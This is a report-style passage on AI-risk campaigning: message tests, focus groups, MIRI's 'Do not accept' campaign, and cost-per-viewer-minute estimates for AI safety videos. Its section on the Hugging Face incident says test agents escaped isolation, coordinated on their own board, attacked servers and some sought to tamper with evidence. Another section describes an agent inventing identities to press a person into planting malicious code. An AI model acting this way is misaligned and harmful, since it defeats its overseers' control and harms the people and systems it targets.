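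The "not yet" answers fit the idea that people misjudge fast growth, though many respondents may just have been describing the chatbots of 2023. One wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down a text message reliably. The survey provides little evidence about fear of death, since people who push a thought away seldom report doing so. But 59% of Americans agreed with the statement in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, which is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

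Many of those who disagreed in the survey objected to the comparison with nuclear war, which ControlAI's headline also makes. Some of them might still have supported action on AI. Rethink Priorities warned that comparisons of this kind could provoke a backlash, though its data couldn't show that they did.

Self-reference has better experimental support, though the experiments were not about AI risk. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people wrote a story about their own lives after a distant risk had come true, with an AI system suggesting details as they wrote. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, concerned cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, concerned a cyberattack on satellites. Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations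 (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

Feeling closer to a risk didn't reliably change what people wanted done about it. Compared with the expert's story, support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. The science funding effect was 0.10 when compared with a group that had written about something unrelated, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger shift on satellites because the subject is less polarising. If they are right, personal stories about AI may work best before political parties take sides on it.

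Trippenbach and colleagues themselves mention a frightening message that worked. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, made the public care more about nuclear weapons although it was about mass death. They explain that it worked because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If that explanation is correct, an extinction message needs a real event that people can compare it with, and the campaigns got such an event in the summer of 2026.

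### The Hugging Face incident

MIRI's campaign site *Do not accept*, citing Reuters and the AI testing organisation METR, summarises investigations into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place while OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to seal off about 1,200 agents from one another and from the internet, but they set up their own message board. Around 700 joined the attack and got their code running on Hugging Face's servers. One in five showed interest in tampering with evidence. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first attacks on other companies to July. OpenAI disclosed the incident at the end of that month, and in August investigators found that it had been worse than the first announcements suggested.

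By chance, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk before and after those revelations. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences raise or lower their approval.

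In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. The writers presumably thought these warnings would carry weight because the three men run companies that build the technology. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August the writers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face story. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

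The script that worked with men and women of both ideologies took its subjects in this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy, and AI as "dehumanizing".
2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain power over others, and AI itself as a threat to humanity.
4. Government action, in the form of specific rules.

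The Engagious script starts with present harms because its writers expected these to make the rest more credible. They had not expected to need a real incident as well. The script draws on both sides of the dispute, opening as Seismic would recommend and then delivering the message ControlAI and MIRI want people to hear.

The rules in the last step included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" at AI companies and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives preferred these to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules.

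Focus groups are small, and participants hear one another's reactions. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, the dial scores or the sponsor. The writers had also changed other parts of the August script. They replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, and admitted that the risk sounds like Hollywood. After that, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek* on their own. The incident is a very plausible cause of the change, but only an experiment that randomly assigned people to one script or the other could isolate its effect. The groups also don't show whether the horror lasted until the following week.

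In the July round, participants also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to mention extinction when they call for incident reports and safety tests. They probably do need to mention it if they want governments to ban superintelligence, because lost jobs and harm to children give people little reason to demand a worldwide ban on systems that don't exist yet.

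### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some AI researchers draw the opposite lesson from the incidents of 2026. *The AI Doomsday Lie* (Di Nuovo and Vinanzi, 2026) describes a test in which an agent based on an Anthropic model invented online identities to press a person into putting malicious code into software. The attempt failed, and the testers had switched off the safety filters. Di Nuovo and Vinanzi, who work on AI and robotics at Sheffield Hallam University in England, call the behaviour "novel and notable" but do not accept that it points to machines wiping out humanity. According to the article's headline, technology bosses want the public terrified, and according to its subheading, the "true AI crisis" is in hospitals and classrooms.

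According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing, which suits the companies responsible. If this is true, the blunt campaigns harm people even when they succeed.

Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of the argument that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) sets out the rival views of AI's dangers, and the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes the three online experiments that compared them, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read about an AI catastrophe, about harms that AI already causes (such as biased treatment and false information), or about AI's benefits. If the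 distraction argument were right, people who had just read about catastrophe should have cared less about present harms.

The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, which still worried them much more. The university reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so a campaign can't use its account to estimate how much a headline would raise concern.

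Both sides of the dispute over messages can cite this result. It agrees with Seismic's finding that present harms worry people more. But it shows that extinction messages can raise concern, which MaxDiff could not show and which is evidence against the idea that people ignore them. Because different participants saw different headlines, the comparison is also better evidence of cause and effect than the Engagious groups.

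The experiments do not rule out another version of the distraction argument. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing about superintelligence might replace one about biased hiring software even if every voter cares about both. Hoes and Gilardi have answered the claim about individuals' concerns, but an online experiment can't settle what happens to political attention. Reading a few headlines also differs from seeing them for years.

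A campaign can put both kinds of concern in one text if they can coexist. ControlAI and Seismic, which disagree about where to start, have both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* also combines the two. It begins with machines replacing human workers, caregivers and companions, then discusses childhood and family, and finally calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The short pledge above the signature box mentions dignity, work and relationships but not superintelligence, so anyone who cites the signatures as support for a ban has to assume that signers read the full text.

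### A worked case: "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign that makes nearly all the choices discussed above. It made the campaign with Don't Panic, a creative agency, and built it around the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. On *Do not accept*, the AI companies appear to present the public with five terms:

- "our AIs are already escaping our control"
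- "we don't understand how they work"
- "we keep breaking our commitments to making AI safe"
- "this will very likely kill everyone"
- "we can't stop, because someone else might build it first"

Each term begins "You accept that", and MIRI answers each with "You don't have to accept this". Readers can open the evidence under each term. The evidence for the first covers the Hugging Face incident. The evidence for the third lists broken pledges, including Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development that it couldn't make safe, which it dropped in 2026. The fourth cites the Center for AI Safety's statement and names Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among its signers. Under the fifth, MIRI argues for a treaty, with sources on the Cuban missile crisis and on how countries agreed to control nuclear weapons.

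The order resembles the Engagious script in that a real incident comes well before extinction. But MIRI leaves out jobs and children and relies instead on resentment that companies have made a decision for everyone without asking. That could be a good choice, since people don't need to understand the technology to dislike having something decided for them. Neither the Seismic survey nor the dial tests covered that theme, so they don't show how well it works. Naming executives under the fourth term is a riskier choice if MIRI wants to persuade conservatives.

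The call to action is a petition that visitors sign with a name and an email address, under the words "Tell AI companies: we do not accept these terms." They can also give their city, job or reasons. Signing takes less than a minute, so it suits someone who has just seen a film. But the petition fits oddly with MIRI's theory of change, because MIRI doesn't expect companies to stop by themselves and wants governments to make them. Elsewhere MIRI asks supporters to press their representatives for an international pause, and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledge too. The petition makes more sense as a first step, since visitors can choose to receive updates and MIRI can then ask them to do more.

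Criticism came quickly from within the AI safety community. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the spending but objected to the film, which MIRI reportedly plans to show in cinemas. Neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. The film tells viewers that superintelligence threatens everything they love without explaining why. According to the post, this misdirects the emotion, because viewers come away feeling that human extinction would be bad, which they already believed. The argument is on the website, but rcc doubts that an unconvinced viewer would go there.

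Two readers disagreed. Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from films, and that many respond better to emotion first and reasons later. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because its absence suggests that hardly anyone really cares. In response, rcc agreed that emotion was a good approach but said that the public judges AI by bad helpdesk chatbots, which make *Terminator* seem a very long way off.

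The dial tests give rcc some support. Everyone in the July groups had presumably heard of killer robots, but it took a true story to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. MIRI puts that story first on its website, but by rcc's account the film gives viewers no such reason to believe the danger is real. Herd's point is about salience, though, and a film that explains nothing might still make AI seem like something the country is worried about.

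All three commenters already knew the arguments, so they can't tell us how the film looks to someone who doesn't. MIRI could find out fairly cheaply by showing the film to a few hundred people chosen at random from a larger group, showing the rest an unrelated advertisement, and asking everyone a day later why superintelligence might be dangerous. If those who saw the film could answer no better than the others, rcc would be right about the missing explanation. MIRI would then have to decide whether to change the film or accept it as a reminder that sends some people to the website.

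## Producing podcasts and videos and counting their reach

Campaigns about AI have mostly found an audience by making their own shows, paying creators who already have viewers, or training and funding new creators. A campaign controls every word of its own shows but has to build an audience from nothing. Established creators bring many viewers, but they also have their own opinions, so the campaign has less control over what they say.

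### Building a network of shows

The AI Risk Network grew out of one podcast, *For Humanity*, whose listing describes a show for "regular people" solely about the threat of human extinction. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired the show's host, John Sherman, in 2025, it said the show had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. Sherman's new job was to add shows that used humour and parental instinct to reach people far from academia and policy.

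The AI Risk Network planned five podcast franchises for the summer of 2025. Besides *For Humanity*, its funding appeal names *Unsafe Mode*, which is for families, and three others:

- *Warning Shots* covers the week's AI risks.
- *Last Laugh* uses comedians to break through people's denial.
- *Am I?* follows researchers who ask whether an AI could be conscious.

Producing several shows gives people more reasons to tune in. Someone who would never choose a podcast about extinction might hear about the subject on one with comedians.

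The network has also widened its range of subjects. In one episode of *Warning Shots*, co-host Liron Shapira argued that AI would raise wages on average, because more productive workers are worth more. In spring 2026 Sherman interviewed Elena Schlossberg, who has fought data centres in Northern Virginia for 12 years, and explained the argument for extinction risk, which she hadn't heard laid out that way before. She doubted that a model would become self-aware, but she thought people might come to rely on AI that made a catastrophic mistake, and she wanted development to slow down. Sherman asked how her group would react if he took ten minutes of a data centre meeting to talk about extinction. An interview like this can reach the guest's supporters as well as the show's regular listeners, many of whom presumably worry about extinction already.

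Money has been the network's main difficulty. Besides the $160,000 from CAIS, The AI Risk Network lists $25,000 from Louis Berman and about $14,000 from other private donors. The shows cost about $50,000 a month to run. The appeal names six people, and warns that without more money the network would have to make fewer or worse shows, leave gaps between episodes and overstretch its staff. It also says that limited promotion keeps episodes from reaching new people. A separate fundraising page, Sherman's *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, shows $250 raised towards a goal of $300,000. Such a page raises little unless somebody publicises it, so the total may be a poor measure of the network's support.

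One reader of the funding appeal asked whether the network had bought its views, after noticing that many videos had large numbers of views but only about a twentieth as many likes per view as videos on other channels. Lindsay Langenhoven, who writes for the network, replied that engagement varies widely and that the project had "recently prioritized reach", especially since its rebranding. She didn't say directly whether it had paid for views, but in another reply she wrote that donations would help cover advertising. YouTube sells advertising that raises a video's view count. This is a legitimate way to promote a show, unlike paying for fake viewers, but some of the people counted may not have chosen to watch.

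### How the link with the Center for AI Safety began and ended

CAIS announced that it had hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and national spokesperson, and had given him a programme of podcasts, emotional video advertisements, work with influencers, newspaper placements and grassroots events. CAIS knew that it was hiring someone blunt, since Sherman described extinction in the same announcement as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

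The evidence about how Sherman's time at CAIS ended is second-hand. In *dirk's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dirk wrote, based on a tweet by Shapira, that CAIS had fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood how great the risk was. A commenter who had reread CAIS's own tweet thought it could mean either that CAIS was giving in to public pressure or that it hadn't expected Sherman to say such things and considered them grounds for dismissal.

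One critic in the discussion took Sherman to be saying that people *should* burn down labs, and called that dangerously close to incitement. Others replied that Sherman hadn't called for violence. It's unclear from the discussion whether Sherman was predicting attacks on labs or wishing for them.

The shows continued under GuardRailNow, the organisation through which Sherman runs the network. CAIS had supplied about four-fifths of the money on the network's list, so losing its funding would have seriously hurt the network. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a former communications executive at Robinhood and Meta, as head of public engagement. Nadhiri's job is to turn CAIS's research into stories for policymakers, journalists, technologists and the general public. The announcement does not mention Sherman or a podcast network.

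### Paying creators who already have an audience

ControlAI's paid video drew about 200 times as many views as everything on its own channel combined. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the *SciShow* episode ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million views and that a collaboration with Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, got 1.4 million. Andrea Miotti told the newspaper that the public gets much of its information from creators. AI safety groups have mostly approached science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on using AI on TikTok.

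An established channel has subscribers who will try a new video because they liked earlier ones, and YouTube has years of data on who else might enjoy it. A campaign can't quickly build either for itself. But working with a channel gives the campaign only temporary access to its audience, because viewers still follow the creator, whose next video may be on an unrelated topic.

ControlAI's view counts would be more useful alongside what it paid. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI called Species, gave typical prices in the discussion under Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). A long video that gets a million views can bring in roughly $30,000 to $70,000 from a sponsor, or 3 to 7 cents a view, with wide margins of error. At those rates, a video with 1.6 million views would cost a sponsor $48,000 to $112,000. These figures are only a guide, because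 an ordinary sponsor buys a short mention, and a creator might charge more for a whole video on the sponsor's subject.

The biggest channel may not be the best one to fund. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) describes a video by a much smaller channel, Siliconversations, made solely to get viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that the Rational Animations video produced far fewer emails.

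### Training and funding creators

The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley brought together experienced creators who had covered subjects such as climate change and romance novels. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. At the closing event, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research told them that technical terms mean nothing to most people. He had learned to talk about extinction by starting conversations in bars, airports and Ubers.

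One fellow, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya and has lived most of her adult life in London. About 70% of her TikTok audience are women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora, and she mostly discusses AI in relation to work. View counts alone would not show that she reaches people whom the usual AI channels miss.

The Future of Life Institute's digital media accelerator gives creators money rather than a course. According to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Some videos backed by AI safety groups explain how researchers measure AI progress or describe existing systems that behaved unexpectedly, rather than discussing the worst forecasts. The Inquirer reports how many projects the accelerator has funded but not how many people watched them, so its results can't be compared with ControlAI's.

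In *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, Mox, a meeting space in San Francisco, proposes a paid, full-time programme in which twenty new communicators would spend three months making videos and podcasts. Mox calls the idea "attention arbitrage" because it calculates that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of people's attention.

That calculation is probably too optimistic for beginners. The 120 minutes presumably come from channels that survived long enough for somebody to study them. A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's work noted that judging video-making as a whole requires also counting the channels that collapsed or never found viewers. Audiences for videos are also very uneven. Spartz's channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, yet one of its videos flopped until a more alarming title helped it reach 10 million views. If a funder backs twenty beginners,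 one or two of them will probably draw most of the total audience, and nobody can reliably predict which.

### "AI in Context" and *The AI Doc*

A new channel can occasionally find a huge audience straight away. In 2025 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel that makes long, cinematic videos about AI risk. The first retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances to superhuman ability within a few years. The second was about the time Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported these results at the end of the year:

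| | "AI 2027" video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

People watched both videos for a little over nine minutes per view, but the first got about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar and the second about 144. The same team made both on similar budgets, so the choice of topic and luck seem to have mattered a great deal. 80,000 Hours thinks the *AI 2027* story attracts viewers whoever tells it, and notes that the BBC World Service also had unusual success with a video about it. People also shared the first video more, with other websites and apps bringing in 4% of its traffic, compared with 1.1% for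 the second.

Each video took nine to eleven weeks to make. The team spent three or four weeks on the script, filmed for about three days in a rented studio with a professional crew, and edited for around a month. A single round of editing could involve more than 200 comments. Writing was the slowest part, and the team was still changing both scripts at the last minute, so it had to film some scenes again. After the videos came out, the team kept testing new titles and thumbnails (the small pictures that people click on).

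80,000 Hours had a newsletter with 500,000 readers, an advantage that most new channels lack. But the newsletter can't explain most of the 8.9 million views, and the share of people who clicked on the video rose after YouTube began to show it to strangers.

Hank Green promoted the second video for free, urging his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would recommend it more widely. 80,000 Hours couldn't see any effect on views, although it thinks Green's post brought in some subscribers. A recommendation doesn't seem to move many people from one channel to another, so a campaign that wants to reach a creator's audience may need the creator to make a video.

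*The AI Doc* (2026), a feature documentary by Daniel Roher, is harder to assess. Roher describes it as "a first date with AI" for people who haven't followed the technology closely. His interviewees included Sam Altman, the MIRI author Eliezer Yudkowsky and the technology optimist Peter Diamandis. Roher told Sherman on *For Humanity* that Yudkowsky and Diamandis were each so convincing that he felt he was losing his mind. He calls himself an "apocaloptimist", meaning he takes both the danger and the promise of AI seriously, so the film doesn't simply repeat the campaigns' message.

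By April 2026 the trailer for *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but this figure doesn't measure the film's audience. A trailer lasts a couple of minutes, distributors usually advertise it, and many people who see one never watch the film. Comparing the film with AI in Context would require ticket sales, streaming figures, and an estimate of how many viewers finished the film.

### How to calculate quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

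In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out how a donor should choose between a podcast network, a TikTok account and a $160,000 video. They were inspired by GiveWell, which estimates how much good health charities do per dollar. Chen works at Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects, and Abramovitch helps distribute its grants. Chen disclosed in the introduction to Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might run a creator fellowship at Mox. They therefore had an interest in showing that videos work, but they also had good reason to want to know which ones do.

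Their measure starts with a viewer-minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person. It then adjusts the minutes for quality and divides by cost:

(views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The calculation works like this:

1. Multiply the number of views by the video's length in minutes and by the average share that people watch. Abramovitch used creators' own records where he could get them, and otherwise assumed that people watch 33%.
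2. Multiply by a weight for the *audience*. A randomly chosen person anywhere in the world counts as 1. Someone with more influence or money, or who might take up work on AI safety, counts for more. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10.
3. Multiply by a weight for *fidelity*, which covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, who has made explainers about AI safety for around ten years. If you would give up four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 1/4.
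4. Multiply by a weight for *alignment*, from −1 to 1, according to how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. A video that calls for faster AI development could score −1 for a funder who wants a pause.
5. Divide by the cost. This includes the value of unpaid work, since someone who makes videos for free could be earning money elsewhere. Abramovitch subtracts income from advertising and sponsors.

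The last step causes problems for financially successful shows. Abramovitch estimated that the interview podcast *Cognitive Revolution* had cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000. If it had earned $750,000, the net cost would have been zero and the formula would have given no result.

*Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, is a simple example. It is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views when a commenter on the study calculated its reach. If people watched a third of it on average, the total is 507,000 × 27 × 1/3, or 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. The film won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute. Using the prize as the cost gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. The commenter didn't know whether the prize had covered Shepherd's expenses and time. Trazzi thinks she may have spent less than $10,000, which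 would more than double the result, but counting her unpaid work as a cost would lower it.

The film's figure of 228 is unweighted. Suppose one funder wants to recruit researchers and gives the film weights of 2 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.5 for alignment. The product of these weights is 0.5, so the film scores 114. Another funder wants voters to understand the danger and gives it weights of 4, 0.8 and 1. Their product is 3.2, so the film scores about 730. These weights are invented, but both sets fall well within the ranges that Abramovitch considers normal, and the second score is more than six times the first.

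Abramovitch found that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, he estimated what a dollar would buy elsewhere:

- About 10 viewer-minutes, if you paid people the world's average wage to watch.
- About 8, if you paid YouTube to promote an existing video.
- About 8 from a Super Bowl advertisement, or 24 after tripling the audience weight because the viewers are mostly American.

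These comparisons somewhat favour the channels, because the channels' results include quality weights and most of the alternatives' results do not. Abramovitch gave every channel a weight of at least 2 for its audience. But the figures for the alternatives leave out the cost of making whatever people would watch, which favours the alternatives. Another organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, calculated 254 minutes per dollar for newspaper and magazine articles that it had helped to place. Its founder warned that this figure relied mostly on circulation figures and might be too high.

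### How the weights and the data change the ranking

Abramovitch and Chen invited people to copy their spreadsheet and enter their own weights. Trazzi, whose channels had scored poorly, did so. He posts clips about AI on TikTok, most of them from other people's interviews. Abramovitch had given the clips a combined weight of 0.1, largely because people scroll through TikTok without paying much attention and short clips convey little. Trazzi replied that most of his watch time came from clips longer than a minute, that 61% of his audience was over 35, and that more than half lived in rich countries. He first gave himself a combined weight of 2, then halved it to 1 after another commenter objected to his fidelity score.

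The two men also disagreed about watch time. Trazzi counted 4,150,000 minutes for his clips, roughly ten times what Abramovitch had estimated from views. At Abramovitch's preferred cost of $26,000, Trazzi's count gives 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18. The clips would then score 16 with Abramovitch's weight, about twice the unadjusted figure for YouTube advertising, and 160 with Trazzi's weight, which would put them among the good channels. Trazzi had a reason to want a higher score, but he supplied evidence for his view of the audience, while Abramovitch relied mainly on his own viewing and on conversations with Chen and others.

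The result for Robert Miles is even less certain. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a total cost of $1 million, then applied a weight of 12, which gives a score of about 379. A weight of 4, the audience score he gave Rational Animations, would cut this to about 126. Miles replied that his channel alone had 46 million minutes, and that his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, added an estimated 97 million. He also thought he had received only about $300,000. He concluded that the study had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

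Some of that correction is debatable. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Computerphile supplied an existing audience, so its costs arguably belong in the calculation too. Still, an estimate can change more than tenfold when a creator supplies his own figures, so small differences between channels' estimates aren't reliable.

Abramovitch based his high weight for Miles's audience on an informal survey. He asked about 50 people, nearly all of them at Mox or a social event called Taco Tuesday, which AI safety YouTubers they knew. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is decent evidence that Miles recruits people to the field, but it gives very little information about which channel would best persuade the general public, so a public campaign that used these weights would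 not be measuring progress toward its own goal.

Michael Dickens, whose review had found advocacy neglected, showed that the ranking also depends on whether one counts views or minutes. He calculated views per dollar from the study's original data. He then ranked the channels again by a geometric mean, which multiplies two scores together and takes the square root, so that views and minutes count equally:

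| Channel | Views per dollar | Place by views | Place by views and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species (Spartz) | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| *The Inside View* (Trazzi's long videos) | 7 | 8 | 7 |
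| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| *Doom Debates* (Shapira) | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Neither ranking uses quality weights. The AI Risk Network comes sixth in both, well behind the leaders. But errors in the original data affect both columns. With Trazzi's corrected minutes, his clips would come first in each. The Future of Life Institute's 35 views per dollar is 17 million views divided by $500,000, but Trazzi pointed out that 17 million was the total for the institute's whole channel, including popular short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He counted about one million views for the podcast itself, which would make two views per dollar. Abramovitch acknowledged that this entry involved perhaps more estimating than any other.

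Rational Animations ranks low mainly because of its budget. It confirmed spending about $4.4 million, which by Abramovitch's account is more than all the other channels combined. Shapira objected that the method is unfair to young shows such as his, because it compares their start-up costs with an audience that is still growing. Abramovitch answered that every creator would predict growth, and that he preferred to count what had already happened. His approach seems right for judging past work, but a donor deciding what to fund next also needs to know whether more money would bring more viewers. Abramovitch noted that his averages don't show this.

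Paid promotion also complicates view counts. Trazzi said that some of the podcasts had bought advertising and suggested checking what share of viewers clicked "like". An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a rate of 0.25%, whereas AI in Context's two videos had rates of around 4% and 6%. Abramovitch didn't mind if a channel bought views, since the expense appears in its costs. Chen agreed that advertising can be a sensible way to distribute a video, but accepted that it reaches less interested people by default. Paid views would therefore need a lower audience weight than other views on the same channel, but few outsiders could tell them apart.

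### What watch time leaves out

Viewer-minutes measure how long a video was playing, but not whether anyone understood it, changed their mind or did anything afterwards. One commenter compared them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the people who avoid malaria. The fidelity weight is supposed to account for understanding, but Abramovitch set it by watching the videos himself and didn't test what viewers had learned.

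Dickens also thought the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. If so, the measure overrates long podcasts and underrates short clips. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, even though the second produces more total minutes.

Abramovitch agreed that minutes lose some value as a video goes on, but thought the effect was small. He was fairly sure he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. The first option totals 300 to 360 million minutes and the second 200 million, so he apparently values a minute of the long video at least about 60% as much as a minute of the short one. He asked Dickens when a video of a minute or less had ever led him to take action.

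Spartz gave some indirect evidence for Abramovitch's view. Advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones, presumably because people who watch short videos buy less, though part of the difference is that long videos have room for more advertisements. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone acts because of a single video of any length. This commenter thought a short clip is useful because YouTube or TikTok will then recommend more videos on the subject to someone who had never heard of it.

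Trazzi proposed counting actions instead of minutes. His formula multiplies views by the three quality weights and by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. By this measure, Siliconversations, which wasn't in the original study, would rank near the top because at least 2.5% of its views led to an email. But Trazzi worried that the measure might be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step towards a career change that takes years. He also suggested two more weights, for originality and for how neglected a type of video is. Both are sensible, but they would bring the number of subjective weights to five.

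Abramovitch acknowledged that minutes are only a proxy for the outcomes he wants, which are thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government. He said the study was a first attempt and shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Chen was more confident about the ranking of the channels than about the value of a quality-adjusted minute.

80,000 Hours has tried to estimate roughly how much an hour of watch time is worth compared with an hour spent reading its website. Video viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably watch less attentively than readers read, but most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. It concluded that an hour of video could reasonably be worth anything from 1/300 to 1/3 of an hour of reading.

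At 11 cents per hour watched, the *AI 2027* video therefore cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour of reading. For the "MechaHitler" video, the range is $1.17 to $117. 80,000 Hours says that even the most pessimistic estimate compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, 80,000 Hours replied that it didn't yet have a final measure of success and so didn't know how much impact they were having.

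## Reaching parents and families

Some campaigns try to reach parents in particular. The AI Risk Network planned a podcast that would talk to parents about extinction. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its allies instead started with chatbots and child safety, and worked with existing parent groups.

### Why campaigners look to parents

Many parents were uneasy about chatbots before any campaign approached them. In a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, 52% of parents worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% worried about a romantic relationship. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the survey came before the press reported Adam Raine's suicide that August, so coverage of his death can't explain the figures.

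Searches for "AI regulation" jumped after those reports, which suggests that some people who read about a death then wondered what the government should do. Nobody knows how many of them were parents.

Campaigns need to handle such cases carefully. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the public's reaction partly by the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They accept that deaths like Raine's may therefore seem more common than they are, but still think vivid stories of present harm help to raise AI's salience, "regardless of how common they may be". They are probably right about salience, but their argument gives campaigners a reason to leave parents with a false idea of how likely such harm is. By March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according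 to the privacy group EPIC (2026). A campaign can report those lawsuits accurately without implying that most children who use a chatbot are in danger.

Child safety also appeals to voters in both parties. *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin*, from the Institute for Family Studies, found that 93% of Harris voters and 96% of Trump voters opposed sexualised chatbots for children. Nine in ten Americans thought families should be able to sue an AI company if its product contributed to harms such as suicide or addiction in their child. The institute campaigns on the issue, and most people would oppose sexualised chatbots for children in any poll.

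For the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. The summary published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. That gap is small for a sample of this size, so child safety probably stands out more for what people will do about it than for how many agree. Parents' groups have members who will travel to a state capitol and testify. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety community sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action.

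### A podcast about extinction for mothers and fathers

The AI Risk Network first tried to reach parents in December 2023, when Sherman made a 53-minute episode of *For Humanity* about what "regular moms" think of AI and human extinction. *Unsafe Mode*, which the network announced around its relaunch in July 2025, was meant to be a show for parents.

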